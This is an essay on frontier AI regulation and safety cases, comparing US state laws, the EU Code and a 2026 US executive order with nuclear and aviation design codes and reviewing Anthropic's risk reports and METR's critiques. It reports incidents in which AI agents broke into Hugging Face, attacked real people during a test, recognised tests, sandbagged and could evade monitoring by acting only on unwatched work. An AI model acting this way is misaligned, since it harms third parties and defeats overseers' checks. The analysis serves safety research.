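The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law sets no limit on how probable such an incident may be.

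Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California can penalize a company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework, so the company writes the rule that the state enforces. Reactor applicants also write their own principal design criteria, but the NRC has to accept them first. California requires no such approval, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The maximum penalty for one violation is also only 0.2 percent of the revenue that brings a company under the law.

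New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts and includes no safety information.

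New York came closer to a safety standard in June 2025, when the legislature passed a version of its law that prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law omits this prohibition.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The bill requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act and assesses its internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and pass. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in audits of military safety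 cases.

### The nearest counterparts to engineering rules

These laws and the Code contain few equivalents of what an engineer would look for in a reactor or airplane code:

| Requirement | Example from reactors or airplanes | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Structure carries 1.5 times the limit load | The EU Code requires an "appropriate" margin, with no number or unit |
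| Redundancy | Emergency cooling works despite any single failure | None; a company must consider that safeguards may fail, but needs no second one |
| Containment | Nearly leaktight reactor building | The Code requires isolated computing environments and protection of unreleased weights; nothing comparable once anyone can download the weights |
| Qualified materials | Approved steels for high-temperature reactors | None; the Code requires checks for tampering with training data, but sets no standard for the data |
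| Failure-rate target | Each catastrophic failure condition no more than about once in a billion flight hours | None; companies set their own tiers, and their risk estimates may be purely verbal |
| Demonstration test | Full airplane evacuated in 90 seconds | The Code requires tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, with no common pass mark |

Technical standards do little to fill these gaps. European standards bodies write harmonized standards at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But the Commission's 2023 request was for standards on "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, which the Act regulates separately. It did not ask for the standardized test protocols that developers of general-purpose models are supposed to use.

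ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. A company can earn a certificate without showing that a particular model is safe. In 2023, the US standards agency NIST published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends that companies decide how much risk they will tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that the framework offered little guidance on how to decide this.

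Voluntary standards can still matter in court. American judges deciding whether a company was negligent consider what was reasonable as well as what was customary. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The owner lost, even though most tugboats had no receiver, because one was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. The paper suggests that courts could use NIST's framework similarly. But a court usually acts only after someone has suffered harm, and a framework about management gives it little basis for judging a model's design.

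### Why nobody has written design criteria

Legislators left out design criteria partly on purpose. According to Brookings, California wanted to collect evidence before regulating further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the dilemma behind that choice. A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A legislature that wanted design criteria today would also face technical obstacles.

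Nobody has a theory that predicts a model's behavior from how its developer trained it. Regulators have managed without a complete theory before. The FAA, for example, relies on the DO-178 software standard, which is backed by decades of safe flights. Frontier AI has no comparable record, so a rule requiring a particular training method would have neither theory nor experience to support it.

Frontier AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety margin. A wing that can carry 1.5 times its expected load has a margin anyone can understand. But if a company's danger threshold is 60 percent on a biology test and its model scores 40 percent, nobody knows how much safer that model is than one that scores 55 percent. The company's next version might also score above the threshold.

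Some margins could be calculated. Suppose the length of the tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, through further training and better tools, and the company retests it every six months. Between tests, that length could grow by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8,

so the company should act when the model reaches about a third of the dangerous level. This works only if the growth rate holds and task length is a good measure of danger.

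In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered limits on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given amount of damage. They thought regulators had the most legitimacy to set these limits, but judged estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for release decisions. They recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the thresholds. Choosing a limit may be easier than estimating whether a system meets it. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit was also rough, but it became useful because engineers could calculate failure rates for most parts of an airplane.

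Another common explanation is that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, which is why AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency. The NRC's long effort to replace its fuel cladding limits supports this argument. But the broad criterion above those limits, "abundant emergency core cooling", has lasted since 1971. Rapid change is a good reason to keep details in guidance that officials can revise easily. The EU Code's drafters, for example, suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A government could still adopt broad criteria now.

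A code could also handle the wide variety of uses. Listing everything a model should do is impossible, but existing laws list a few kinds of harm instead, and a code could have a section for each, as Part 25 has sections on fire. The remaining difficulty is that the same ability can be useful or dangerous. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a rule cannot simply minimize that ability in the way a reactor rule minimizes leaks.

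Design rules can still address intelligent adversaries, even though such adversaries make failure rates hard to use. Part 25 requires cockpit doors on airliners to resist intruders and withstand an impact of 300 joules. That rule works because there is a limit to how hard people can hit a door. By contrast, a method of defeating an AI model's safeguards can spread online within hours and work on every copy of the model.

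The EU Code partly specifies the attacker for model theft. Companies must protect their models against outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. For misuse of a released model, the Code requires only that testers match the skills of the relevant attackers, whom the company identifies.

The most unusual obstacle is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, 3,000 of them would reveal the problem about 95 percent of the time. Now suppose it recognizes 99 percent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 30 tests are then informative, and the chance of seeing no failure at all is

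0.999^30 ≈ 0.97.

The company's tests would probably find no problem with a dangerous model, and running ten times as many would still miss the problem about three times in four.

Wings and batteries do not have this problem, but Volkswagen's diesel cars did. Engineers had programmed them to reduce their emissions during official tests, but investigators could measure the same cars on the road. Under the EU Code, companies should minimize the risk of deception during testing and give evaluators suitable access to the model's internal calculations and written reasoning, and to a version with the fewest safeguards. These measures should help, but nobody can yet say how much of the problem they remove. I think this problem and the lack of a margin are the strongest reasons for having no numerical pass mark, because both undermine the measurement a pass mark would depend on.

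### What a government could require now

Those obstacles matter much less for rules about the company's computers and staff. Preventing the theft of a model's weights is mostly ordinary computer security, and the EU Code already has a list of measures that looks like a design code. Companies must:

- keep a register of every device and location where they store the weights;
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate;
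- require more than one proof of identity for access, and review who has access at least every six months;
- check the backgrounds of people who could read or change unreleased weights;
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

An inspector could check most of these in a few days. A company may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, much like the FAA's finding of equivalent safety. The Code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing them.

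The Code requires tools that detect suspicious activity on the company's networks. A regulator could build on this by requiring companies to log every command run by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by using software tools) and to keep the log where the agent cannot alter it. An inspector could check this by asking for one day's records and then trying to delete them using an agent's account.

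A rule on access could similarly allow an agent only the accounts and network connections its task needs, and require someone to try to break the agent's isolation before a risky test begins. The Code suggests releasing models first to vetted users, but leaves the choice to the company.

Governments have gone furthest with incident reporting. The EU Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must later explain the root cause and report any pattern it has found in near misses.

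Such rules would be worth having even if nobody could write the rest of a code. They would reduce theft, escapes and cover-ups, but complying with them would not show whether a model is safe to release, because a customer can ask a released model for help with a poison without stealing the weights or evading a log.

### The 2026 incidents as an accident record

Ziosi and colleagues report that some once-hypothetical risks are now documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorized access to outside databases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving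 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

The Hugging Face case is detailed enough to support some rules. The agents were not isolated as intended, so a regulator could require developers to test the isolation between agents, block outside connections by default and have a monitor that can stop the whole test. EASA wrote its rules on engine cowls in much the same way, after reports showed crews kept missing open latches.

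A rule addressing why the agents attacked is harder to write. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. A rule to prevent attacks for that reason would have to change how companies train models, and no investigator has traced the attack to a particular training decision that other companies could avoid.

Calculating a rate from these cases would also require knowing how many hours OpenAI's agents had worked. Nineteen cases would mean one every 53,000 hours if the agents had worked for a million hours, but one every 53 million if they had worked for a billion. Investigators could show that Boeing's prediction for the 787 was wrong because operators knew how many hours their airplanes had flown. Companies also choose much of what they publish, so a developer that has disclosed nothing may have safer agents or may just be less open.

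Reporting laws could supply better data, but California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The attack fits more easily into the EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

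California will also publish too little for engineers to learn much. Its incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymized, combined information. New York's summaries, which begin in 2028, will have the same limits on incident information. Engineers could learn what was wrong with the 787's nail test because the NTSB published its investigation in detail, rather than just an annual count of battery fires.

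## Safety arguments for frontier models, from templates to Anthropic's risk reports

A developer with no design criteria to meet can still argue that a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear, offshore and defense companies already made arguments of this kind, called safety cases, and in 2024 researchers began adapting them to frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since come closest to writing actual safety cases for frontier models. Its risk reports assess how large the dangers from its models are and argue that those dangers are acceptable.

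### The parts of a safety case for a model

Two proposals from 2024 shaped much of the later work. In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- the model might be able to, but the controls around it would prevent one;
- the controls might fail, but the developer has good reason to trust how the model will behave;
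- other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge the model safe.

A developer would start at the top of this list and move down as its models became more capable. The arguments become harder to support further down the list, because a developer can test whether a model is able to do something, but trusting the model requires predicting what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

Buhl and colleagues say a safety case should contain an objective, an argument that the system meets it, evidence for the argument, and the scope within which it holds. In their example, the objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million per year. The scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant that reports suspected misuse to staff. The scope also includes an allowance for a year of improvement from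 better prompting and software tools and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model has used up that allowance, the developer needs a new safety case.

The objective resembles an aviation limit, but the argument for meeting it contains no failure rates. The developer asks experts which capabilities would be dangerous, tests the model for them, and concludes that a model without them meets the objective. Getting from those test results to "less than 1 in 10 million" is a matter of judgment. Buhl and colleagues offer the example only to show the format and do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

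They also distinguish a safety case from the company-wide safety frameworks that California and the EU Code require. A safety case has to show that following the framework makes one model safe enough, so the developer must also defend the framework's thresholds.

### An inability argument for cyberattacks

Arthur Goemans and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), published a template for one such argument in 2024. A developer might apply it like this:

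1. The top claim is that the model, released as planned, does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. The developer lists the ways it could create one, called risk models. One might be an amateur using the model to break into a hospital's network.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack, such as finding and exploiting a planted flaw in a practice network.
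4. The developer decides how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets and how many attempts.
5. The model fails the tasks, or scores below a limit set in advance.

If every step of the argument holds, the model cannot significantly help an attacker. The developer does not need to know what users want or how the model would behave if it were more capable.

Each step can fail. For example, the list of risk models may be incomplete. A developer writing such a list in 2024 would probably not have included anything like the attack OpenAI's test agents made on Hugging Face.

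A proxy task may also be harder for the model than a real attack would be for a person using the model. If an attack has five stages and the model fails at one, a person who can do that stage unaided may be able to complete the attack with the model's help on the other four.

A test's result also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time, a tester who gives it ten attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who gives it 500 is almost certain to see at least one.

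Finally, a low score may understate the model's ability, because the tester may have prompted it badly or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Feakins and colleagues find another gap in the template itself, which places evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument for why that evidence is enough.

By 2026 this template no longer fit the strongest models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, was the first language model able to find severe software flaws automatically in large numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards will stop attackers.

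Testers also have trouble finding tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic, because it could not settle the question with its tests alone.

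### What three million prompts can show

A developer can also test a finished model with its safeguards on, by sending it prompts and counting the dangerous replies. The formula for failure-free testing of flight software, *t* ≈ 3/*p*, works equally well with prompts in place of hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, a developer needs

3 ÷ 0.000001 = 3 million

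independent prompts without a failure. If customers send a billion prompts a day, a model exactly at that limit will still fail 1,000 times a day. Supporting a limit of one failure a day would take 3 billion clean results.

Someone also has to grade the replies. At a minute each, 3 million replies would take one person 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. A developer can have another model grade them, but any failure the grader misses counts as a success. If the grader misses nine failures in ten, 3 million replies with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only one in 100,000.

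Most failures would do little harm, so disasters would be rarer than dangerous replies. At a thousand failures a day, or 365,000 a year, the chance that any one failure led to 1,000 deaths would have to be below about 1 in 3.7 trillion to meet the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example. The developer cannot establish that by counting replies, and so needs a separate argument about how much harm a dangerous reply could do.

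Even the one-in-a-million limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, and the way people use a model changes over time. Suppose that after release, 2 percent of prompts come from a new kind of product that the test did not cover, and the model fails on one in 10,000 of them. That adds 2,000 failures a day, twice what the limit seemed to allow for all prompts.

Adversaries also choose their prompts rather than sending random ones. If 10,000 people copy a way around the safeguards that works half the time, they will get about 5,000 dangerous replies from a model that passed its test.

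The model may also recognize the test, which makes a good result hard to interpret, as an incident at AISI shows. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

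AISI later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer or just better at spotting a test, and counting clean results does not distinguish between the two.

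### Tests at release and hazards during development

The AISI incident happened during testing, which a safety argument about release would not cover. It supports the main criticism in the 2026 paper by Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers and lawyer at York. They argue that most proposed AI safety cases begin too late. In these cases, the developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behavior, finds none and concludes that the model is safe to deploy. In other industries, engineers list the hazards before they build anything and record how each later decision deals with them.

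The York paper describes how this could work for a model that might help someone make a weapon. The hazard arises partly because the developer cannot remove all the relevant science from the training text. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some will still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or add more protection. A log records each hazard, the measures against it and who accepted the remaining risk.

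Some of the work the York authors criticize had a deliberately narrow scope. Clymer and colleagues said they focused on deployment decisions and that developers could adapt their approach to training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed updating a safety case throughout a system's life. But the York authors also object to a later proposal that treats arguments about a company's organization and culture as useful only for weak systems. They think such arguments matter more as models become more capable and harder to understand. The Nimrod review supports their view, since it blamed the organizations as well as the engineering.

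A hazard log would have helped at AISI, because an entry for "the model reaches real computers during a test" would have required someone to justify leaving internet access on. AISI has since stopped leaving it on as standard practice.

The method is less helpful for decisions about training. The York paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, on training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. In tests, the training cut scheming from more than 10 percent to less than 1 percent. But if it also taught the models to recognize tests, the true reduction could be much smaller.

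The York paper also suggests Britain's "reasonably practicable" test. But while an offshore operator can estimate how many deaths a fire wall would prevent, an AI developer cannot do the same for a round of safety training. And if the possible harm includes human extinction, almost any cost could seem justified.

The York paper also acknowledges that frontier AI has few existing regulations and standards to draw on, while engineers in other fields derive many of their safety requirements from them. An AI developer could keep a careful log and still have to decide for itself how much control is enough.

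### Arguing toward a conclusion

Some AI researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that the format has bad "epistemic effects" because it directs effort toward defending a conclusion when developers should be collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues read an old British military standard as requiring evaluators only to confirm one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop". Nancy Leveson made a similar criticism of safety cases in other industries.

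Feakins and colleagues reply that Bowen's group misread the standard, because British military rules require people to keep reassessing a system until it is retired. They also think Greenblatt is describing a badly written safety case, since the method is meant to gather evidence about risk throughout development. But they concede that the AI safety cases published so far could become paperwork that confirms what the company already believes. They describe good practice but don't explain how to get a company to follow it when it has a release date to meet.

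In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants outside investigators to form their own hypotheses, test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could check the reasoning, and the public could judge which evaluators were good.

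This is a good argument against treating a safety case as something an auditor can tick off. But a written argument gives critics specific claims to attack, which a collection of test results does not. Anthropic's reports have been useful in this way, because METR could say which claims it accepted and which it did not.

### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as a trial in October 2025. The report concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A misaligned model pursues something its developer did not intend.

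Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident both that its Claude Opus 4 model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It did not think these two points were enough, so it also examined the most likely routes to sabotage one by one.

As its models improved, Anthropic relied less on their being too weak to do serious damage and more on their being unable to hide it. The pilot's first claim was an argument from inability, that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 began with expectations based on earlier models, followed by tests of the new model's behavior. Inability came third, as a narrower claim that the model could not undermine those tests. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview examined abilities such as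 keeping secrets and reasoning in ways that people cannot read.

### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is 186 pages long and covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger, unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff used heavily. The report deals with misalignment, AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

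The misalignment section describes eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular projects. It could help future misaligned models by hiding flaws in code or corrupting their training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running secretly inside Anthropic, and it could interfere with another AI developer's research or a government's decisions.

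Anthropic makes eight claims to show that the risk is low. The most important is Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The other seven are:

| Claim | Main reasoning |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Known bad behavior seems to come from trying too hard to finish a task |
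| 3. Severe misalignment that affects most of a model's behavior, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely | Earlier models showed none, tests found none, and models trained to be misaligned were easy to spot |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low | Similar evidence, though weaker; the models also lack the ability to carry out a catastrophe |
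| 5. Anthropic would probably stop harm from the misalignment in Claims 2 and 4 | A model would probably try more than once, and monitoring would catch it |
| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to stop harm from the misalignment in Claim 3 | Mostly that such misalignment is unlikely to exist |
| 7. The list of dangers is good enough | Anthropic looked carefully for others |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | It would be hard to do undetected, and few people would want to |

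Several of these claims depend on Claim 1. Anthropic treats the lack of evidence of severe misalignment as a sign that there is none, which makes sense only if a model could not hide it. Suppose Anthropic's tests and its monitoring would each miss a badly misaligned model one time in ten. If their failures were independent, both would miss it one time in 100. But a model with strong covert capabilities might get past both, just as a shared fault can disable two backup channels on an airplane. If there is a 5 percent chance that the model is good enough at hiding to evade both, the chance that both miss it is at least 5 percent.

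Claim 5 has a similar weakness. If monitoring covers 90 percent of a model's work and catches half of the harmful actions it covers, a single attempt has a 45 percent chance of detection, and the chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts is 99.7 percent. But if the model can tell which work nobody monitors and acts only there, monitoring catches none of its attempts, however many it makes.

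The ratings are also hard to combine because they are words. Suppose a model is "very unlikely" to be badly misaligned, meaning 1 percent, and Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to stop the harm if it is, meaning 70 percent. The chance that the model is badly misaligned and Anthropic does not stop the harm is then 0.3 percent. Reading the same words as 5 percent and 55 percent is also reasonable, and gives a chance of about 2.3 percent, more than seven times as high.

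Anthropic acknowledges serious limits. It says that its models may have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could appear suddenly in larger models. It was less confident in part of Claim 3 after the attack on Hugging Face, and it had not yet reviewed the records of the AISI incident. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is weak evidence of whether people can trust Claude.

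Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. SiliconANGLE reported that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

The report makes other disclosures that affect how far its argument can be trusted. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including an instance in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic had also let its training process grade some of the models' written reasoning. A model graded this way may learn to write what the grader likes, which could make its reasoning less useful to monitors that read it for signs of trouble.

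Another disclosure is that Anthropic's contractors chatted with its models for eleven months, until April 2026, without the filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Reviewers cannot find such a lapse by reading the safety argument, just as they cannot tell from an oil platform's safety case whether the operator follows it.

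### What METR could see

METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot, with varying access. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and answered its questions in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) agreed with the conclusion, and both organizations revised their documents during the review. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report. METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment test results.

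METR has also rejected Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. METR could not withhold approval as the NRC or the FAA can, but its objections led Anthropic to plan changes to the report.

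Some of METR's assessments depend largely on what Anthropic tells it. In its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. It drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. This arrangement risks repeating what happened with the 787's nail test, when the FAA accepted a supplier's result without learning what conditions the test had left out.

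### METR's verdict

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's judgment of the eight claims. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

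Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

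Most of Anthropic's eight claims are about the models' behavior and the company's ability to catch misbehavior. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because the damage the models could do was limited, a point that appears in the reasoning for Claim 4. Boeing's enclosure for the 787 battery also relied on a limit to the possible damage, but that limit held because a battery's energy is fixed, whereas each new model can do more than the last.

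### When inability runs out

METR's November reviews dealt with how quickly that limit is moving. Anthropic's policy has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which SiliconANGLE describes as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August Anthropic said it had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

This time METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. It also thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

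A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

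Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could describe some of the redacted material only in general terms, and it said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Greater access made METR's judgment better informed, but a regulator reading the published version would have to take much of that judgment on trust.

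As its models become more capable, Anthropic will have to rely more on the parts of its argument that METR found weakest. If a model can cause a catastrophe, the company must show that its safeguards would stop the model or that the model would not try. Showing either depends on detecting misalignment, which METR doubts Anthropic's methods can do reliably. It also won't be obvious when Anthropic can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, since METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities in June.

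Faster progress also makes each safety argument go out of date sooner. A safety case that allows for a year of improvement lasts only six months if models improve twice as fast as expected. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 97 days after that date, and by then Anthropic had issued its safety documentation for Mythos 5.1.

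## Approving frontier models in the United States in 2026, and proposals for a license

METR can criticize Anthropic's safety arguments, but it can't stop the company from releasing a model. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. Officials had no licensing law or published safety standard to apply.

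### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, about two months after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos Preview model could find flaws in software. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer systems. One section, on new AI models, gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

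The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying, decides which models qualify.

Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure. The order sets no waiting period between the partners' access and public release.

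The same section disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another provision, nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court.

The benchmark only determines which models officials want to examine, and the order contains no standard for deciding whether a covered model is safe to release. It is as if the FAA had defined which airplanes need a type certificate but had no Part 25 for judging whether they are safe. The section also leaves out biological weapons and loss of human control, which the EU Code requires companies to assess.

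The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, identifies other gaps in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new money, and it is unclear which agencies have the resources to build the benchmark.

### Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6

On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals, but here the public lost all access. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Businesses that relied on the models had no warning and no way to know what would restore access.

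On June 26 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said officials had asked for this limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

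The framework was not due until August 1, so officials were influencing releases before they had finished designing the process. They published no criteria for either decision. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a test during those twelve days, gained new safeguards, or waited while the partners fixed their own software.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. On September 9, a coalition wrote to the president asking for its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on October 13, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). That paper lists several open questions, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer in the program may still share its models with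 foreign governments.

De Mooy cites reports that in June the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. By August roughly 100 organizations had early access to covered models, but the government had not published the criteria for access.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should establish:

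- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The Accord is broader than the executive order. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyberattacks, and the controls should also keep models from breaking into computer systems on their own. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

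The Accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

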